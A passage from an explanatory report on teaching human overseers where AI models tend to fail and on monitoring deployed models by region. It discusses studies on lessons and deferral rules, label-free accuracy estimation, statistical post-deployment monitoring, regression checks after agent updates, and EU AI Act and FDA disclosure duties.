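| Person with model, no lessons | 77.2% ± 1.4 | 75.0% ± 1.7 |
| Lessons | 82.6% ± 1.3 | 74.4% ± 1.7 |
| Lessons and recommendations | 79.9% ± 1.4 | 73.7% ± 1.8 |
| Recommendations only | 81.4% ± 1.8 | 69.8% ± 1.8 |
| Practice on Domino's groups, no descriptions | 80.4% ± 1.4 | Not tested |

On road images, people who received lessons were 5.4 points more accurate than people who didn't (the paper also gives this as 5.2). The difference was significant after correcting for multiple tests (p = 0.042), but given the standard errors, the true gain could be from about 2 to 9 points. People who received lessons also took less time per image, 5.9 seconds compared with 7.8 for those who didn't.

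The descriptions probably didn't produce this gain, because they were nearly all alike. One, "city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", would fit almost any image in the dataset. Practice with feedback may have been enough. People who practised on Domino's groups didn't do significantly better than untaught people, but the 2.2-point difference between them and the people who had full lessons could also easily be due to chance.

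Everyone in the study, including the untaught group, also received a card with the model's accuracy on certain kinds of image. The card listed 62% accuracy on images with one to four traffic lights and 86% on images with none. These figures are of little use to someone trying to find out whether an image contains a traffic light.

The descriptions for the exam questions were much clearer, and most named a subject, such as marketing or sociology. Yet the lessons had no effect on accuracy. Mozannar and colleagues point to the 20-point gap between the model and people working alone. Advice to ignore GPT-3.5 in a weak subject helps only people who know the subject better than GPT-3.5 does. GPT-3.5 also gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer. Some of these included a statement that the question lacked information, which may have been enough of a warning without the lessons.

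Showing recommendations without lessons may have done harm. Accuracy on the exam questions was 5.2 points lower than without recommendations, though the difference was not significant after correcting for multiple tests (p = 0.101). People also took six seconds longer per question. On road images, people who had taken the lessons pressed the "use AI" button on 66.5% of images when they saw recommendations and on 25.5% when they didn't, but they were no more accurate.

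### Two ways to measure whether teaching worked

The exam study measured team accuracy, the share of cases that the person and the model get right together. It depends on more than whether people know where the model fails:

team accuracy = share accepted × model's accuracy on those + share kept × person's accuracy on those

In the Wikipedia experiment, for example, the taught group let the AI answer 55% of the questions. The group scored 50.7 on those and 67.6 on the rest, which gives about 58 overall.

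A lesson can help people choose which of the model's answers to accept, but it doesn't make them better at the cases they decide themselves. For example, a road-camera operator who is worse than the model on rainy nights would make more errors after learning to ignore it then. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar problem in an experiment where people saw a model's two most likely answers. When the model was wrong, 61% of people adopted its suggestion, and those who rejected it answered correctly only 28.9% of the time.

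Team accuracy can also rise without anyone learning where the model fails. If the model is better than people at nearly everything, they can improve by accepting more of its answers.

Stringham and colleagues therefore repeated the exam study, this time measuring whether people could tell in advance when to avoid the model. They reused the descriptions and many of the questions. Participants said whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain for each of 20 questions, both before and after taking the lessons. Their scores rose in 18 of 20 cases (p = 0.0009), with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.88, which is usually considered large.

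The result is less convincing than it looks from these numbers. No untaught group answered the questions twice, so nobody knows how much a second look alone would have changed the answers. The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends, recruited through the researchers' own network, so they may have tried harder than most people would.

The scoring is a bigger problem, because responses appear to have been marked against the lessons, not against whether GPT-3.5 got each question wrong. Five of the 20 questions matched none of the descriptions, so the correct response was "uncertain". Participants scored 0% on these five before the lessons, when they had no descriptions to compare them with, and 63% afterwards. That change would add about 16 points (63% × 5/20) to the average score. The average gain was 20 points for people without a graduate background in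 computer science and 11 points for those with one. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from learning when no lesson applied.

Scoring people against the model's actual errors would create a different problem. The model gets 40% of rainy night images wrong, so an operator who expects it to fail on every one will be mistaken 60% of the time, despite applying a good rule. A better test might be to ask people how many of ten such answers they expect to be wrong, and compare their estimate with the model's error rate in that region.

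Team accuracy is the right measure when an overseer's staff, such as radiologists or camera operators, must settle every case themselves. Anticipating the model's failures matters more when people have another option. A patient who knows not to trust a chatbot about asthma can call a doctor without being able to judge an asthma attack, and a manager can write a deferral rule without being good at the cases it covers.

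Crowdworkers can produce lower-quality data, which may also have hidden a real effect in the exam study. Stringham and colleagues planned to use crowdworkers too, but in a pilot with six people they found nonsensical explanations and misunderstandings of the task. Even after they rewrote the instructions, they trusted only two of six responses. Mozannar and colleagues excluded only participants who failed every attention check.

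### Recognising a case that matches

People may remember a lesson and still apply it to the wrong cases. Stringham and colleagues found large differences between subjects:

| Subject | Correct before lessons | Correct after lessons | Named in a lesson? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% | Yes |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% | Yes |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% | Yes |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% | No |
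| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% | No |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% | No |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% | No |

Scores rose in ten subjects, all named in the lessons except business ethics, and fell in four that the lessons didn't name. Participants expected the model to fail on moral scenarios 16 times before the lessons and only three times afterwards. They had probably applied the sociology lesson, that the model usually succeeds, to these questions. On statistics questions, they seem to have made the opposite mistake, applying a warning about quantitative calculations and avoiding the model when they should have used it.

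Software can check which cases a description applies to and show it only for those. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 crowdworkers, who spotted fake hotel reviews, labelled satellite images or identified birds. Each person judged 30 cases. The AI was a mock-up that was 95% accurate on 20 of the cases, 40% accurate on five from one group and 20% accurate on five from another. For hotel reviews, the first group was short reviews and the second was reviews with more than three exclamation marks. A third of the participants had no AI, a third saw its answers, and a third saw its answers plus a note beside each of the ten cases from the two groups, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

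People who saw the AI's answers and the notes were more accurate than people without an AI on reviews (by 6 to 22 points, with 95% confidence) and on birds (by 0 to 16 points). The difference was not significant on satellite images, where people working alone were already right about 90% of the time. These comparisons don't separate the effect of the notes from the effect of the AI's answers. Adding the notes to the answers did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any of the three tasks.

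The notes helped most clearly with two similar woodpeckers. People who saw the AI's answers without a note did worse on them than people with no AI, and the notes removed this disadvantage. On hotel reviews, the notes didn't significantly improve accuracy in either of the difficult groups. Reversing the AI's answer on reviews with more than three exclamation marks would have been right 80% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues think the notes weren't actionable enough, because people who knew that the AI was probably wrong still didn't know whether to override it.

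The notes also tended to make people rely more on the AI in cases without a note. This was harmless in the experiment because the AI was right on 95% of those cases. If the list of error regions is incomplete, though, this added reliance could make people less careful about the failures the list leaves out.

### Letting people write the rules

People can also write rules for software to apply, so that nobody has to remember them. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) tried this with 240 crowdworkers and a model that detects toxic comments. Each rule was a keyword that marked where to trust the model, not where to distrust it. The system reported a comment only if it contained one of the keywords and the model classified it as toxic.

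Participants searched for a word, looked at the comments containing it and the model's predictions for them, and decided whether the model was reliable enough on those comments. They had no correct answers to check the predictions against. A comparison group wrote ordinary keyword rules, which reported every comment containing the word, whatever the model predicted.

On Wikipedia comments, which were similar to the model's training data, a higher share of the reported comments was toxic with the participants' rules than with the model alone or the ordinary keyword rules. The rules could even use harmless words such as "you", which worked well because the model could usually distinguish personal attacks from ordinary remarks.

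The model made many more errors on Reddit comments, which were less familiar to it. The participants' rules still did better than the model alone, but they did no better than ordinary keyword rules, because comments containing certain slurs were nearly always toxic and could be identified without the model's prediction. People who write such rules should therefore compare them with the simplest alternative, especially after moving a model to new data.

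Some participants also saw a list of the words that most often influenced the model. The list helped them write rules faster, but on Reddit their combined rules were less precise than those of people who saw only the predictions. The list included a common swear word that Reddit users often write without meaning to attack anyone, and seeing it there may have led people to choose it without checking it carefully.

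These participants succeeded at a task similar to the one that half of the Wikipedia question group failed. It helped that most people already know which words are insulting and that software can check for a keyword without error. The study measured how many of the reported comments were actually toxic and gave little weight to toxic comments that the rules missed, so a safety system that has to find most failures would need a different test.

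### Preparing lessons for an overseer's own staff

The studies taught or displayed between two and ten regions, but none varied only the number of lessons, and none compared short descriptions with long ones. There is therefore no good evidence for a particular limit on the number of lessons or the length of descriptions, although it seems sensible to start with the few regions where a change of habit would prevent the most errors.

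Advice on wording has more support. The results by subject suggest that a lesson should name the kinds of case it covers and similar kinds it doesn't, as in "sociology, but not moral scenarios". The results on hotel reviews suggest that it should also say what to do instead of accepting the model's answer. For the road cameras, "On rainy nights, ignore the model and check the radar" would probably work better than "The model is 60% accurate on rainy nights", if the radar does better in those conditions.

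An overseer should also check what each person has learned. Half the participants in the first study finished nine lessons with the wrong rules, and a trainer could have discovered this by reading what they wrote. With ready-made descriptions, the trainer can show people new cases, including some that no lesson covers, and ask which lesson applies.

Experience with a model doesn't replace teaching people when not to rely on it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people use an AI to draw diagrams and varied its error rate from 10% to 50%. People used the AI less when they saw more errors, but errors on easy tasks didn't reduce their use significantly more than errors on hard ones. People can therefore adjust their overall reliance without being taught, but the experiment didn't test whether they would also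 learn to avoid the AI on one kind of case and keep using it on others.

Results from crowdworkers may not carry over to trained staff, who may need less help to spot an error and be better able to correct it. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared crowdworkers with tutors on decisions about teaching. When an AI suggested a wrong label, crowdworkers were wrong 75.5% of the time and tutors were still wrong 66.0% of the time.

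The overseer's safest approach is to run a small trial. Half the staff, chosen at random, would take the lessons, and both halves would then judge the same new cases with the model's help. The trial should record team accuracy and people's estimates of how often the model fails, separately for cases inside and outside the taught regions. It would need a fair number of people, because even with 50 in each group, the road-image study could measure the effect of its lessons only to within about four points.

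## Monitoring a deployed model region by region

Staff and software can follow a rule perfectly and still make mistakes if the region has changed since someone last measured it. An overseer therefore has two numbers to watch for each described region, its share of cases and its error rate. Software can update the share with every incoming case, because the membership test doesn't need correct answers, but they are needed to measure the error rate.

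### Watching the traffic

Suppose a wet winter raises the case share of rainy night images from 6% to 12%, while the error rates inside and outside the region stay the same. Of every 10,000 images, 1,200 now come from rainy nights, and the model gets 480 of them wrong (40%). It also gets about 524 of the other 8,800 wrong (6.0%). Without labelling any new images, the operator can calculate that the overall error rate has risen from 8% to about 10%, although the model is the same.

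Several other numbers change with the traffic. The error coverage of "night and rain" rises from 30% to 48%, its lift falls from 5 to 4, and reviewers have twice as many of these images to check. It makes sense to store the error rates and recalculate everything else from current traffic.

An imperfect membership test hides part of the change. The test described earlier, which catches 90% of matching images and wrongly flags 5% of the others, would flag 10.1% of images before the wet winter and 15.2% during it. That looks like an increase of half, not a doubling. The operator can correct for this:

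true case share = (share flagged − wrong-flag rate) / (catch rate − wrong-flag rate)

For the wet winter, this gives (15.2% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 12%. Rainy nights also come in runs, so the share in any one week is not very informative. Comparing the share with the same months of last year, or with weather records, is more useful.

### Estimating accuracy without new labels

Chen, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Mandoline*, extended this kind of calculation to many overlapping slices. Their method has four steps:

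1. The user writes slicing functions, short programs that answer yes or no for each case, such as "is it night?".
2. The software applies them to old cases with known answers and to new cases without.
3. It gives each old case a weight, chosen so that every slice has the same share of the weighted old cases as of the new ones.
4. The weighted accuracy on the old cases is the estimate for the new ones.

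With a single slice, each case's weight is its group's share of the new data divided by that group's share of the old data. A rainy night image would count 12 / 6 = 2 times and any other image 88 / 94 = 0.94 times, which again gives an error rate of 10%. The user can also tell the software how reliable each slicing function is.

In one test, the researchers raised the share of blurry photographs from 1% to 30% for a model that classifies faces as male or female. The model classified 97.5% of sharp faces and 91% of blurry ones correctly, so its overall accuracy fell from 97.4% to 95.6%. Mandoline's estimates of accuracy were off by 0.16 percentage points on average, compared with 1.74 points if one assumed that accuracy had not changed. The test was easy because only the share of blurry photographs changed and every photograph was already labeled as blurry or sharp.

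A harder test moved eight models that judge whether one sentence follows from another to much more varied text. Nobody had labelled how this text differed, so the slices used only each model's answers and how uncertain it was. The accuracy estimates were off by 3.6 points on average and 5.9 at worst, compared with 6.2 and 15.6 without adjustment. That is good enough to detect a large drop in accuracy, but not to confirm that accuracy has stayed within two points.

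Reweighting assumes that the correct answer for each input has not changed. If the city decided to count people on electric scooters as pedestrians, some of the old labels would be wrong, and the estimate would be wrong too.

The slices must also capture every change that affects accuracy. If the wet winter brought heavier rain and the model now got 60% of rainy night images wrong, the true overall error rate would be 12.4%, but reweighting would still give 10%. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem when they tried Mandoline on sentence pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first. With one slice for that property, the estimate was off by 16.9 points. The second sentence failed to follow from the first in only 1.7% of such pairs in the original data but in half of them in the new data, so the same slice now contained very different cases. Adding slices for negation,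 sentence structure and the model's uncertainty reduced the error to 5.9 points.

Adding one more slice, from a classifier trained to tell old data from new, reduced it to 0.6. However, the researchers had moved 1% of the new pairs, with their correct answers, into the old data. Reweighting can't help with a kind of case that is absent from the old data, such as images from a newly installed thermal camera.

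Nothing in the estimate itself shows when these assumptions have failed, so an overseer still needs some new labels to check it.

### Spending a labelling budget

Suppose the road-camera operator can get 500 correct answers a month. The table shows how precisely four ways of using them would measure the two error rates, with 95% confidence.

| Rainy night images | Other images | Margin on overall error rate | Margin on region error rate |
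|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (random sample) | 470 | ±2.4 points | ±17.5 points |
| 58 | 442 | ±2.2 points | ±12.6 points |
| 200 | 300 | ±2.6 points | ±6.8 points |
| 400 | 100 | ±4.4 points | ±4.8 points |

The second row, which divides the labels in proportion to case share × √(error rate × (1 − error rate)), gives the most precise overall rate. But the third row seems the best choice here, because it measures the region far more precisely and loses very little precision on the overall rate.

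The operator then has to weight each region's results by its share of cases (6% and 94%). Counting errors across all 500 images without weighting would give an error rate of about 20%, because rainy nights are heavily overrepresented in the sample.

When several regions are monitored, more labels should go to those where a change in the error rate would alter a decision. In the earlier example, handing an image to a person was worthwhile if the model's error rate was above 20%. The rate on rainy nights could fall from 40% to 30% without affecting that decision, but the rate for low sun is at 20%, so even a small change could affect it.

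Where people already review every image in a region, their answers can also serve as labels, as long as the model keeps running on those images in the background. If reviewers err on 10% of images and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the 40% error rate inside the region would look like 42%, and an error rate of 6% outside it would look like almost 15%. Labels therefore have to be much more accurate outside the region than inside it.

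### Testing for change inside a region

A small sample from inside a region can reveal a change that a large general sample would miss. If the error rate on rainy nights rose from 40% to 50%, the overall rate would rise only from 8% to 8.6%. Assuming the original rates are known exactly, the operator would need about 150 labeled examples from rainy nights to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise there. To have the same chance of detecting the overall rise, the operator would need about 13,000 labeled examples drawn at random from all conditions.

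In a position paper, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that clinicians now check deployed models by hand, sporadically and mostly on average performance. They propose formal tests with known error rates instead. One set of tests looks for changes in the data and another for a loss of performance, since a change in the data may or may not harm the model. The performance test raises an alarm only if there is good evidence that:

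old performance − new performance > tolerance

The tolerance is the largest drop the hospital would accept. Without one, a large enough sample would set off an alarm over a trivial change.

The road-camera operator could apply this test to rainy nights with a tolerance of five points and 200 labels a month. If the true error rate were no higher than 45%, an alarm set to go off at 103 or more errors would do so by mistake in at most about 4% of months. It would detect a rise to 55% in about 86% of months, but a rise to 50% in only 36%. Running the test every month on several regions also requires a correction for multiple testing.

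Errors can also move from one kind of case to another without changing the average. If the model made 90 more errors on rainy nights and 90 fewer on dry ones, the total would still be 800. Dolin and colleagues describe a test that detects such changes by comparing how the cases' features and the model's correctness occur together in the old and new data. The test can't identify which cases are affected, which they list as an open problem, along with the shortage of labels and the detection of gradual change.

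The proposal's tests assume that cases within each period are independent, but images from the same rainy night resemble each other, so 200 images from two nights are much weaker evidence than 200 from forty nights. The proposal also doesn't cover language models, whose answers can vary from one run to the next.

### Failures that are not on the list

A monitor that watches only known regions can't detect a new one. Suppose the city installs a new kind of street light that appears in 3% of images, and the model gets 30% of those images wrong. The overall error rate would rise by only 0.7 points. A monthly sample of 300 images from outside the known regions would include nine or ten with the new lights, and the model would get about three of those wrong. Nobody would notice the pattern unless they collected errors over several months and searched them again.

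In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested whether clustering could help with this, using the same simplified version of Domino as in their October 2026 study of enlarged hearts. To check it on a known failure, they added two marks to chest X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, and made both more common on images with the disease. They treated the lines as a recorded attribute and the tag as an unrecorded one. Comparing images with and without lines missed the larger performance gap caused by the tag, but Domino found groups that showed it.

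On unaltered chest X-rays, the software repeatedly found groups on which the model was less than 60% accurate, compared with about 90% on most groups. Grouping patients by recorded attributes such as age, sex and other illnesses revealed no group with such low accuracy. On photographs of skin lesions, accuracy was only 5% in one group of 738 images, 17 of which showed a malignant lesion. The skin-lesion groups matched recorded features such as colour and size fairly well, but comparing lesions by those features alone didn't reveal the gap in accuracy.

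The 5% is less alarming than it sounds. The model must have called at least 680 harmless lesions malignant to get so many of these images wrong, so the group is mostly false alarms. This software tends to put false alarms in the same group. Malignant lesions are also rare in this collection, so most of the model's "malignant" answers may be wrong in other groups too.

The comparison with recorded attributes is also uneven. For each patient, the researchers averaged the model's accuracy over all the recorded groups the patient belonged to, which pulls extreme values toward the middle. They also compared one attribute at a time, and searching combinations of attributes might have found groups on which the model was less accurate.

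Both datasets were existing collections, so the study doesn't show how the software would perform on a live stream of patients, but it suggests a useful routine. A hospital could count how many new patients fall into each group, which needs no labels, and send a sample from any fast-growing group to a specialist. If the model does badly on that sample, someone can describe the group and test the description on fresh cases.

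### Why descriptions expire

An update to the model is the most obvious reason to distrust an old description of its failures. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of four changes to an AI agent that fixes software bugs. It divided 500 test tasks into slices and compared the failure rate in each slice before and after each change.

| Change | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Slices that got worse |
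|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 replaced by Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced by Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| New instructions for submitting work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| New format for giving commands | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Even when the agent improved overall, it got worse on some slices. In the last two rows, only the prompt changed, so an overseer can't assume an earlier description of the agent's failures still holds just because the underlying model is the same.

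The counts probably exaggerate the problem. Each slice contained 5 to 19 tasks, and a single extra failure counted as worse. Muse and colleagues also built the slices so that the old version either solved nearly all the tasks in a slice or failed nearly all of them. A slice that the old version solved completely can only stay the same or get worse, and some of these slices would probably get worse even if the researchers reran the old version.

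A description can also become outdated when the model is used on different people. If a hospital starts X-raying outpatients as well as inpatients, "patients without a chest drain" will include many healthier people, and the old error rate for that group may no longer apply.

People may also avoid a rule, especially if it slows them down. Suppose each rainy night image waits an hour for a reviewer, and some local offices start to enter the weather as "dry" to avoid the delay. If they did this for half the images, the region's share of cases would fall from 6% to 3%, which could be mistaken for an improvement. The 300 relabelled images would add about 120 errors outside the region, raising the error rate there from 6.0% to 7.0%. A fall in the region's share that weather records don't explain is a reason to check how people apply the rule.

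### Retesting after a change

An overseer can treat each description as valid only for the version and the period in which someone tested it. A retest could work like this:

1. Keep a record with each description of the model version, the prompt, the date, the membership test, and the numbers of matching cases and errors.
2. Retest whenever any part of the system changes, a region's case share leaves its normal range or an error alarm sounds, and otherwise on a fixed date.
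3. Run the new version on the stored cases, and count separately the answers that went from wrong to right and from right to wrong.
4. Label a fresh sample of current cases, since the stored ones can't show how the region itself has changed.
5. Keep, reword or withdraw each rule, then search the new version's errors for regions that are not yet on the list.

The separate counts in step 3 matter because a fall from 240 errors to 210 could mean that the new version corrected 30 errors, or that it corrected 130 and introduced 100 new ones. In the second case, the model now fails on a different set of images, and "night and rain" may no longer be the best description of them.

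Rerunning an image classifier on 10,000 stored images takes little compute, so an overseer can rerun it on all of them. Rerunning an AI agent may take much more, because the agent may take many steps on each task. CASPER therefore uses a few reruns from each slice to rank the slices by how likely performance on them is to have got worse.

CASPER reads the logs of the old version and computes ten signals for each task, such as how much of the agent's work was testing and how often it edited the same file. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate solutions, groups tasks with similar signals and the same outcome into slices. After the change, CASPER reruns one to four tasks per slice. It uses the changes in failures and signals to predict whether each slice got worse, improved or stayed the same, and lists the ones that probably got worse first.

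Muse and colleagues compared this ranking with a random order, using a score that is higher when the worsened slices come earlier. With one rerun per slice, CASPER scored 8% to 34% higher than the random order, depending on the change. With four reruns per slice, it scored 37% to 46% higher. The largest gain at any setting was 49%.

This comparison favours CASPER because the random order needed no reruns. Four reruns in each of 52 slices come to 208 tasks, enough to test about 21 randomly chosen slices completely. The researchers also didn't compare CASPER with simply ranking the slices by how many of the rerun tasks newly failed. The evidence covers only one agent framework and one kind of work.

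CASPER's slices have no descriptions, so an overseer can't use them directly as rules. But the same approach could work with described regions. The overseer would rerun a few cases from each region, then fully retest the regions whose results had changed most.

### What providers have to disclose

A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system, often can't do all this without help from the provider that built it. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some of that help for "high-risk" systems:

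| Article | Who has the duty | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | State in the instructions the system's accuracy, the known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it and, when appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice unexpected behaviour, and override or stop it |
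| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and inform the provider where relevant |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life |

Article 13 covers circumstances in which accuracy is lower, such as rainy nights. But it doesn't require providers to search for error regions, so a provider that has never looked for them may have little to disclose.

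These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules in Articles 13, 14 and 26 to two dates, which the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The National Law Review gives employment, education and credit assessment as examples.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

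The amendment sets no separate date for Article 72, but the article covers only high-risk systems. The rules that define those systems start on the same two dates, so Article 72 should have little practical effect before then. Providers must follow a written monitoring plan, and the Commission must publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027. It would help deployers a lot if the template required case shares and error rates by region.

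If a system is already in use when the rules start to apply, the Act covers it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private clinic could therefore keep using an older X-ray model without ever receiving the disclosures in Article 13. Until the rules apply, a deployer's best option is to ask for the same information in the purchase contract.

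The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical AI, issued non-binding principles with its Canadian and British counterparts in 2021. The principles advise giving users clear information about a model's performance for appropriate subgroups and about its known limitations. Dolin and colleagues report that the FDA's guidelines on medical software also emphasise statistically valid monitoring of performance in real use. They cite a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment, so a hospital shouldn't assume that the vendor is monitoring the tool.
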